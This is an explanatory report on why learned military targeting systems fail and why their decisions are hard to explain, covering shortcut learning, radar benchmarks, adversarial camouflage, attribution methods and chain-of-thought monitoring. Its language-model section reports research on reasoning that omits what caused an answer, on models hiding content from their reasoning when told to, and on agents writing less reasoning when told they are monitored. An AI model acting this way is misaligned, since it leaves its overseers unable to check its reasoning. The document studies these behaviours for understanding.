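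The same paper describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

A shortcut causes no visible errors until a distribution shift, such as a move to new terrain, means the clue no longer appears with the target. But a shift can also cause errors in a model that has learned the intended feature. For example, a model that recognizes launchers only by their launch tubes will miss them when fog hides the tubes.

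### The story of the tanks and the weather

The best-known example of a shortcut is probably a legend. In the usual version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network passed its test on held-out photographs but failed in the Army's own trials, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell the weather apart. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to 1992, finds no primary source for it. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed.

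The essay traces the story to a talk in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that a tank-finding network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone confirmed this.

In a documented case from the same essay, Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the trained classifier used them, instead of the insects, to tell the classes apart. The team discovered this only from a map of the image regions that had influenced the output.

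### Background clutter in military radar images

The closest thing to a real tank story comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes. In the 1990s the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA produced MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles. Fu and colleagues used it for their experiments with wrong labels. MSTAR has been a key benchmark for three decades, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), and deep networks now score about 99 per cent on its standard test of ten vehicle types.

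A network can get much of that score without seeing the vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of 128 by 128 images, leaving a frame of background 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

This shows that the background contains a clue, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The vehicle alone is also enough for 98.5 per cent accuracy. An older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarises, gives better evidence that a network uses the background. When they removed the clutter (the radar return from the surroundings), a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle (27 per cent). Some of that drop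 may have come from the blank areas themselves, which can differ from the training images as much as a new background does.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background clutter in an image each contributed to a network's score for the correct class. They calculated how much the score changed, on average, when they added each region to different combinations of the others. In eight networks with test accuracies of about 93 to 98 per cent, clutter supplied between 27 and 50 per cent of the total contribution. The network with the highest test accuracy depended on clutter the most, with 50 per cent of the contribution coming from clutter and only 27 per cent from the vehicle.

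A model can identify a vehicle from the grass around it because of how the images were made. The scenes were all flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation change its radar return. They found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to its background differed between vehicle types and followed nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, the background contributed less to the results, but the larger networks still used its texture. The records that might explain why each vehicle had its own kind of background are not public.

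### New scenes and new viewing angles

A newer radar collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in cities, factories, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Shaya found that the background helps reveal the vehicle type there too. With the vehicle removed, a network still scored 63.3 per cent on the standard test, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Leakage may explain part of that score, because the standard test is a random 30 per cent of the images and can include near-copies of training backgrounds.

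The collection also has a test in which the scene changes. Networks train on sandstone and bare soil, then face factories, cities and woodland. Shaya's results, in per cent correct, were:

| What the network saw | Held-out images, training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

In new scenes the network did better with the background removed, so the background was misleading it. But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so most of the failure has other causes. *ATRNet-STAR* explains that nearby buildings can put a vehicle in radar shadow and trees can add their own echoes, which changes the image of the vehicle itself.

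Viewing angle matters about as much. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angle from which the radar looked down. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Other changes reduced accuracy much less. In *ATRNet-STAR*, the best networks scored 89 per cent on a radar frequency band they had not trained on and 85 per cent on new polarisations (orientations of the radar wave). Knowing only that conditions have changed is therefore not enough to predict how well a model will do.

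### Equal test scores, different models

In the launcher example, sand was the better predictor, so every training run would have come to rely on it. The data can also leave the choice open. Suppose the tube is visible on all 1,000 launchers. Tube and sand then occur in exactly the same images, and only the sum of their weights affects the training loss. With *b* = −5 and a sum of 10, these three models are equally good on the team's data:

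| Tube weight | Sand weight | Test accuracy | Probability of "launcher" for a civilian truck on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0.993 |

Training adds the same amount to both weights at each step, so any difference between them comes from their random starting values.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. They trained a standard image network 50 times on the same everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The 50 models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the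 test images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's ordinary score did not reliably predict how it would do on distorted images.

Two of the models, picked at random, also gave different answers on 24.5 per cent of ordinary test photographs and on 50.9 per cent of photographs showing the same classes of object in unusual settings.

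A test score rules out the patterns that would have produced a different score, but it doesn't show which of the remaining patterns a model has learned. If developers retrain the model on the same data, its score can stay the same while its behaviour in the desert changes.

### High confidence on unfamiliar images

A model's wrong answers matter more when it gives them high scores. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. An experimental target recognition program had first worked with one sensor's slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but, in Simpson's words,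 "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate, not its score in an earlier test. Simpson blamed the training data but did not say how many images the test used or how the Air Force counted a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so we cannot tell from his account which change mattered most.

Confidence can stay high because of the way classifiers calculate it. A model with *k* classes usually turns their scores into probabilities with this formula:

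p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k))

The model's probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes it has. If those classes are "launcher", "truck" and "bus", the model must divide the probability among them even when the picture shows a crane. The crane's long arm might produce scores of 6, 1 and 0, which gives "launcher" a probability of 0.99. The formula that converts scores to probabilities doesn't measure how much the picture resembles the training images.

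Larger scores also produce higher confidence, whatever made them larger. Scores of 3, 0.5 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 0.88, and doubling all three raises it to 0.99. In a simple model that only adds up weighted pixel values, doubling the brightness of every pixel would double the scores without adding any information about the object. Training also tends to inflate scores, because larger scores keep lowering the loss even after the model classifies every training image correctly.

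Developers can adjust a model's probabilities to match how often it is right on held-out images, a step called calibration. The match may not hold if the sensor changes. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs and differ only in their random seed. The relation between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical in both models for the four camera types in the training data, but differed markedly between them for a fifth.

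### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues note that the change can be too small for a person to see. It can still have a large effect because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 921,600 numbers in a camera frame by a weight, with an average size of 0.005, and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker shifts each number by 0.004, about one brightness level in 255, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 921,600 × 0.005 × 0.004, or about 18, which is enough to turn a confident "no" into a confident "yes".

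People and networks also weigh visible features differently. When Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks classified it as an elephant because they rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports natural-looking camouflage that fools vehicle-detection software. The camouflage still worked after the team pasted the vehicles into other backgrounds with different weather and seasons, though that test used edited photographs, not painted vehicles.

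### Larger and more varied training data

Many of these failures come from small, uniform image collections, and developers now have better ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network is unlikely to learn something as crude as overall brightness. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs, and they randomly crop, brighten and recolour the images during training. The essay acknowledges that biased collections still cause failures, but says the problem is not particularly serious or common.

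Evidence from everyday photographs largely supports this. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models on six new kinds of image distortion and found that the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. It used new distortions because the older ones might have appeared in the training data, which would make the models look more robust than they were. The amount of data may not be the main reason for the improvement. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) cites research that attributes the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to the nature of its training data and not just the amount. It is still unclear which aspect of the data matters.

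More data also reduced underspecification but did not eliminate it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger network first trained on 300 million images. Its average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5 per cent, up from 19.7 per cent. Pairs of models now disagreed on 9.4 per cent of ordinary photographs, but still on 25.3 per cent of those with unusual settings.

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues tested CLIP-type models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, covering more and more of each picture with artificial snow, rain or bars. In one family of models, the smallest version scored 70.5 per cent on uncovered pictures and kept an average of 56.0 per cent of that score as the cover increased. The largest scored 88.5 per cent and kept an average of 76.6 per cent of its score.

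The team then adapted another model to the 18 types by retraining only its final layer on 16 pictures of each. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent, but the share of that accuracy it kept under artificial snow fell from 54.0 to 36.0 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before the adaptation and 32 per cent after it, so the adaptation hardly improved performance in snow.

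Results on real footage are mixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the same models, without adapting it, on 289 images of vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model scored 81 per cent on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third, a low-quality one. Three videos are too few to show which result is typical.

Developers can generate artificial images of a new region when real ones are scarce. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) did this for aerial photographs in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. They improved a standard measure of vehicle detection by 4 to 23 per cent compared with training only on images from the original region.

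Radar has benefited least. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, with one first trained on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1 per cent on the standard MSTAR test. With the vehicles removed from the images, the radar network scored 79.2 per cent and the other 73.3 per cent, so training on more radar images had made it better at using the background. On the new scenes in ATRNet-STAR, the radar network scored only 16.8 per cent. The test covered one radar network with one training recipe, and 180,000 images is few beside 300 million, so the result does not rule out gains from much more radar data. But such data are hard to get. Defense One points out that armed forces may have plenty of images of one kind, such as overhead views, and very few of any other, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

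Adding correct data can create a new shortcut. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network trained on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles, 45 degrees apart, and images of ten other types from only one of those angles. When tested on the ten types from the angle missing from their training images, it identified 9.0 per cent correctly, compared with 22.4 per cent when none of the 40 types had training images from that angle. It mistook 89.5 per cent of the test images for one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate that angle with those 30 types. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only the network's choices, not its confidence. Because a sensor's viewing angle is normally known, Shaya suggests that software compare it with the nearest training angle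 for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

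## If every number in the model can be read, why can nobody say why it chose a target?

A weight in a trained network means nothing on its own, because its effect depends on the other weights. The network also stores what it has learned in patterns across many units. An engineer can copy out every weight and repeat every multiplication behind a score of 0.94 for "launcher" without finding out whether the launch tube or the sand under it produced the score. Several methods can partly answer that question, but some popular ones have produced convincing pictures that depended little on the model.

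### Secrecy, lack of expertise and opacity

People call a targeting system a black box when its owner keeps it secret, when they lack the training to read it, or when even experts with full access can't work out why it gave a particular output. Here, "opacity" refers only to the third case.

An owner can end secrecy by handing over the files, though armed forces rarely want to. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) expects military AI to stay highly classified, partly because the details could help an enemy poison the training data or interfere with the system. She notes that Israel has released little about how its targeting tools in Gaza work.

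Outsiders can also have partial access to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels. Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the values that the network's units take for a given input, and the ability to retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documents and internal test results. At the time, auditors of the leading commercial systems mostly had black-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider too little for reliable explanations.

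Lack of expertise also has a simple remedy. A sailor who can't read the code of the ship's gun can ask an engineer to explain the speed limit. But even the engineer who built a target recognition model may be unable to explain why it chose a target.

### The training run and the finished model

An investigator with full access can ask how training led a model to rely on sensor B's stripes, but needs different evidence to tell whether the finished model's score for a particular truck depends on stripes.

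A training run is hard to follow because it involves so many small changes. Training a network with 25 million weights for 50,000 steps makes more than a trillion of them, each in response to a handful of images. A team that saved the data, the code and the random seed may be able to replay the run, but it would still have the same trillion changes to follow. Records from outside the model, such as the count of labels by sensor in the sensor B example, are often more useful.

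People can understand how a model was trained and still not understand the finished model. A team may know that every launcher in its training images stood on sand, and that training therefore favoured sand as a clue, yet not know how much sand matters in an image taken at dusk in the rain. But a buyer who has only the weights can find by experiment that stripes raise the score without learning why.

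### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the result on. Many networks use a rule called ReLU, under which a unit outputs zero if its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. For one hidden unit with one input *x*:

h = max(0, w × x + b)

The next layer multiplies *h* by an outgoing weight *v*. If *w* = 2, *b* = −1, *v* = 0.4 and the input is 3, the unit outputs 5 and adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the score. Doubling *w* and *b* and halving *v* gives *w* = 4, *b* = −2 and *v* = 0.2. The unit then outputs 10 and still adds 10 × 0.2 = 2. The two versions agree for every other input too, because halving *v* cancels the doubling of a positive sum, and a negative sum stays negative when doubled, so the unit still outputs zero.

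The same rescaling works with any positive factor and for each unit separately. A weight of 200 in one place can therefore matter less than a weight of 0.1 in another, so a reviewer who looks for the largest weights may miss the ones that matter most. The units of a layer can also swap positions, along with their weights, without changing any output.

This ambiguity is only a nuisance, since a program can rescale every unit to a standard size before anyone looks at it. The harder problem is that the units themselves often don't stand for anything a person would recognise. Consider two units, A and B, in an invented network that has learned about launch tubes, crane arms and rows of bus windows:

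| In the image | Unit A | Unit B | Launcher score (A + B − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch tube | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crane arm | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Row of bus windows | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Crane arm beside a bus | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network represents three concepts with two units. Unit A responds to launch tubes and cranes, and unit B responds to launch tubes and buses, so an engineer who studied unit A alone could not say what it is for. The arrangement works as long as cranes and buses rarely appear together. When they do, the network's internal values are exactly those for a launch tube, so its score is positive and it flags a launcher that isn't there.

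Researchers call this sharing superposition. Real networks spread each concept over far more units, so the overlaps are usually partial. A layer of 1,000 units can hold only 1,000 patterns that don't overlap at all, but many more that overlap slightly, and training produces these overlapping patterns whenever they lower the loss. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely studied image network in which one unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

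### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the launcher score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A program can calculate this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. An analyst checking a truck flagged as a launcher would be reassured by a bright patch over the long tube on its back, but not by a glow across the surrounding sand.

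Gradients can mislead when a model is very confident. The probability *p* changes with the score at a rate of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. A feature that settled the answer can therefore have almost no gradient left. A method called integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a blank image *x₀*, usually black, and gradually fading in the real image *x*:

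attribution = (x − x₀) × average gradient on the way from x₀ to x

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero as the calculation passes back through the network. Grad-CAM works from one of the last layers and highlights a coarser area of the image.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew new maps as they went. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what a network has learned should change completely. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers the team randomized.

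After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values had lost any relation to the original map. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture, so the picture's outlines show up in the map whatever the gradient is. In another test, they shuffled all the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to read it. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no learning.

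Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, even a random network will respond mostly to the digit, so similar maps from trained and random networks don't prove that the method ignores the model. They placed two objects side by side in new images, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld thought the tests might be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones, but they did not conclude that guided backpropagation was trustworthy.

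Their objection matters for military images because a standard MSTAR radar image also shows one vehicle in the centre. An analyst would expect the map to highlight the vehicle whether it came from a good model, a bad model or an edge detector. Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image influenced the model. If it highlights the tube, the model may have responded to the tube's shape, its paint or its shadow.

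### Local approximations

A local approximation is a simple sum that approximates the network's scores for one image and slightly altered copies of it. LIME, one such method, divides the image into perhaps 50 patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the network's score for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores. The analyst sees a short list of patches and their weights, for example "tube patch +0.31, sand at lower left +0.22, cab +0.05".

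SHAP shares out the credit according to a rule from game theory. It adds the features in every possible order and averages how much the output rises when each one arrives. The desert launcher model from the discussion of shortcuts has only two features, so the calculation is short:

| Order of adding | Rise due to tube | Rise due to sand |
|---|---|---|
| Tube first (0.004 → 0.076 → 0.999) | 0.072 | 0.923 |
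| Sand first (0.004 → 0.989 → 0.999) | 0.010 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.041 | 0.954 |

If a launcher is on sand with its tube visible, the analyst would correctly learn that sand accounts for nearly all of the score. Fifty patches have about a thousand trillion combinations, so the software tries only a sample.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both "complete", meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the output for this image and the output for a baseline, such as a black image. This can hide what an analyst needs to know. For example, a model's launcher score might depend only on the brightness of one patch. The score is 2 if the patch is black, 6 if it is mid-grey and 2 again if it is the light grey that the camera recorded. Because the patch is the only feature, its attribution against a black baseline has to be 2 − 2 = 0. An analyst would conclude that the patch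 doesn't matter, although darkening it to mid-grey would triple the score.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They considered methods that are complete and also "linear", which means that if a model adds up separate contributions, the method treats each feature as it would on its own. For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule for interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Two models can have identical attributions and respond in opposite ways to the same change.

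The guarantee has to hold for every model the network could represent, including very odd ones, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. They point out that medical researchers had taken SHAP-type values near zero to mean that a clinical trial's entry rule had no effect on its result. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which describe the model's behaviour close to the image, but these can fail when the question is about a bigger change, such as a different landscape.

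### Counterfactuals

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model many times. A counterfactual explanation does this by changing the image and recording how the output changes. For the launcher on sand, the analyst would see the probability fall from above 0.999 to 0.989 in a copy without the tube, and to 0.076 in a copy on farmland. This would show that the ground mattered more than the tube, without requiring a theory of how the network works.

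One edited picture proves little, because the editing may leave marks that influence the score. A team could paste the same truck onto 100 sandy and 100 grassy backgrounds. If the model flags it on 96 of the sandy ones and 11 of the grassy ones, the editing marks probably don't explain the difference, since all 200 pictures have them. Running the model on all 200 would take four seconds at 20 milliseconds an image.

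The weakness of this method is that somebody has to think of testing the background. Software can search for the smallest change that reverses the model's answer, but it will often find a faint adversarial pattern that no person can see or interpret. Several explanations may also be correct at once. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) gives the example of a picture classified as a horse, perhaps because of the tail, the hooves or the background. The software can give any one of these explanations and leave out the others, and it cannot determine which one the user needs.

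### Explanations and their users

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the American defence research agency, studied whether explanations help people, in a programme it had devised in 2015 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions a user might ask of a machine, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" Heat maps address only the first question. A soldier with ten seconds to approve a target has more use for an answer to the last, which depends on how the model has performed in similar conditions.

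Gunning and Aha (2019) explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the programme's evaluations measured users' understanding, trust and task performance. These measures can change in opposite directions. For example, if a clear picture makes an operator trust a wrong answer, trust rises and performance falls.

Users in the DARPA studies generally preferred systems that gave explanations. The explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. However, Mohan reports that the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse. An analyst who receives a heat map, a list of attributions and three edited pictures for each of 40 trucks has 200 more things to look at. Mohan concludes that operators would need training in how to read explanations.

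### Tracing circuits inside the network

The methods described so far compare what goes into a network with what comes out, or follow gradients through it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the steps between input and output. They record the values of a network's units for a very large number of inputs, then train a second model to break those values down into a long list of patterns, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. In the invented network with units A and B, this would ideally separate "tube", "crane arm" and "bus windows" again. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, trace which features raise or lower others, and check the result by switching features off.

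For the truck flagged as a launcher, an analyst might see a diagram in which "long cylinder" contributes 20 per cent of the score and "sand texture" 70 per cent. If the score collapsed when the analyst switched off "sand texture", that would confirm that the diagram describes the actual mechanism. Simple circuits of this kind exist in image networks. Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by combining units for windows, expected at the top, with units for wheels, expected at the bottom. But in the next layer, the network spread its information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

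Most recent work concerns language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models answered individual questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, then used them to answer Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The team got a satisfying explanation from this method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

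Wang and colleagues also had success with this approach when they found a "toxic persona" feature behind malicious answers. But such features are not always the best tool for a practical job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that features of this kind were worse than a much simpler statistical method at detecting harmful requests. The team reduced its work on these features as a result.

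As of 2026, researchers can sometimes show convincingly why a model gave a particular answer, but they can't guarantee an explanation for every answer. A weapon's developers could use these tools to look for a suspected shortcut before deployment. But an operator who asks during an engagement why the model chose a particular truck may well get no answer.

### Written reasons from language models

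A decision-support system that uses a language model can give reasons for its choice in words, but those reasons may not be what caused the choice. Suppose such a tool reads five intelligence reports and proposes a building as a likely command post, citing truck traffic at night and a new antenna. The analyst can check whether the trucks and the antenna exist. Even if they do, the model might have picked the building because one of the reports quoted an earlier analyst's guess.

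Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This is better evidence than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses the text to work out its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that future changes in how developers build models could make this monitoring less useful.

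In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's notes mention the real cause of its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. A guess quoted in an intelligence report is much like the professor's remark, so a model choosing targets might also follow it without mentioning it.

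Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, their model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from textbooks, separately from the way it learned to add.

These tests used easy problems, and a model doesn't need notes to follow a hint or add two numbers. On a hard problem, it may need to write down the steps to reach the answer, and the notes then have to contain much of the real reasoning. The notes therefore become less reliable as models can do more without them, and this ability increased sharply in 2026.

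Researchers measure how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning by having it answer immediately and comparing the problems it solves with the time people need for them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in those tests had managed problems of about six minutes.

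*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* arrived at a similar but looser figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, from 37 sets of tasks. Astra got at least 98 per cent right on ten of them, so there were too few hard problems to find the limit of its ability. To get an estimate, the testers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed Astra would fail them. Performance also varied widely between tasks. Without notes, Astra solved every problem in a test of chained look-ups but only 31 per cent of the sudokus.

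*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and nobody designed it to. In the model's official documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI doesn't expect this to reverse. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training on text improves models' ability to reason without writing out the steps, as do some changes to their architecture.

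Newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI told models to leave certain content out, recent ones did so more successfully than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models would do it unprompted. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

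Even so, written reasoning remains valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading it can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs. In one test, Astra monitored other AI agents for sabotage. It caught 99 per cent of cases when it could see their reasoning as well as their actions, and 54 per cent when it could see only their actions, with the same low rate of false alarms. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that in such monitoring, one AI agent typically reviews both the actions and the written reasoning of another.

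Notes that reveal an agent's plan to sabotage a task may still omit the reason for an ordinary judgement. Choosing one building from five short reports might take a person 15 minutes, so a model like Astra could make that choice before writing anything. An analyst who suspects that the quoted guess influenced the choice can also test this with the counterfactual method. If the tool proposes the building in 90 of 100 runs with the guess in the report and in 20 of 100 without it, the guess was a major cause, whether or not the written reasons mention it.

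### Accuracy and readability

Developers could instead use a model that people can read directly, but many writers on military AI assume that this would reduce accuracy too much. Mohan states the usual view that models simple enough to understand directly perform worse and are hard to scale up to real tasks, while the best systems perform well because of the complexity that makes them opaque. Marijan mentions a compromise in which developers train a short decision tree to imitate the network and read the tree instead. She warns that such a tree only approximates the network, and cites scholars who say it offers an "ersatz understanding".

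A simpler model that imitates a network can match all of its answers and still give the wrong reasons for them. If every launcher in the data has a visible launch tube and stands on sand, a one-line decision tree, "tube, therefore launcher", agrees perfectly with a network that responds only to sand. An analyst reading the tree would see a sensible rule that the network does not follow.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, rather than opaque models with simplified explanations added. A simplified explanation must be wrong for some inputs, she argues, because if it were right for all of them it could replace the original model. She also disputes that readable models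 are less accurate. In her best-known example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as a secret commercial program used by American courts. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, she argues, a simple one is likely to be among them. Readability can also improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find and correct mistakes in its data.

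The argument is strongest for data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of offences. Individual pixels in a camera frame don't have such meanings, so a short list of rules about them won't work. For images, Rudin points to networks that justify an answer by comparing the image with training examples. An analyst would see the flagged truck with a box around its tube, next to a training photograph with a similar box and a similarity score. On photographs of bird species, such networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. But a deep network still calculates the similarity, and it may match the two boxes because both contain sand.

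Another design splits the task in two. Networks detect parts, and a written rule combines them, such as "launcher if a tube and at least four axles are present". The screen would show "tube 0.96, axles 5", which the analyst can compare with the picture. The part detectors remain opaque, but each detects something simple enough for a person to check by eye. The design needs labels for tubes and axles as well as for whole vehicles, and it cannot use any helpful clue that nobody thought to name.

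The loss in accuracy also depends on which scenes developers use for testing. Shaya's vehicle-only radar network scored about two points below the whole-image network on familiar scenes but eight points above it on new ones. The vehicle-only network was no easier to read, but Shaya had limited it to evidence that a person would accept, and a readable model would be limited in the same way. If Shaya had tested only on familiar scenes, the limit would have seemed only to reduce accuracy.

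## Has a learned targeting system failed in this way in practice?

By early December 2026, no public investigation had traced a wrong strike to a fault in a targeting model's training, although militaries had used AI tools to help choose thousands of targets in Gaza and Iran. The case with the most published detail is an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, where the evidence points to old data and skipped checks. The most specific allegation of a training fault, about an Israeli system, comes from an anonymous source, and Israel's army disputes the reports about that system.

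### The Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

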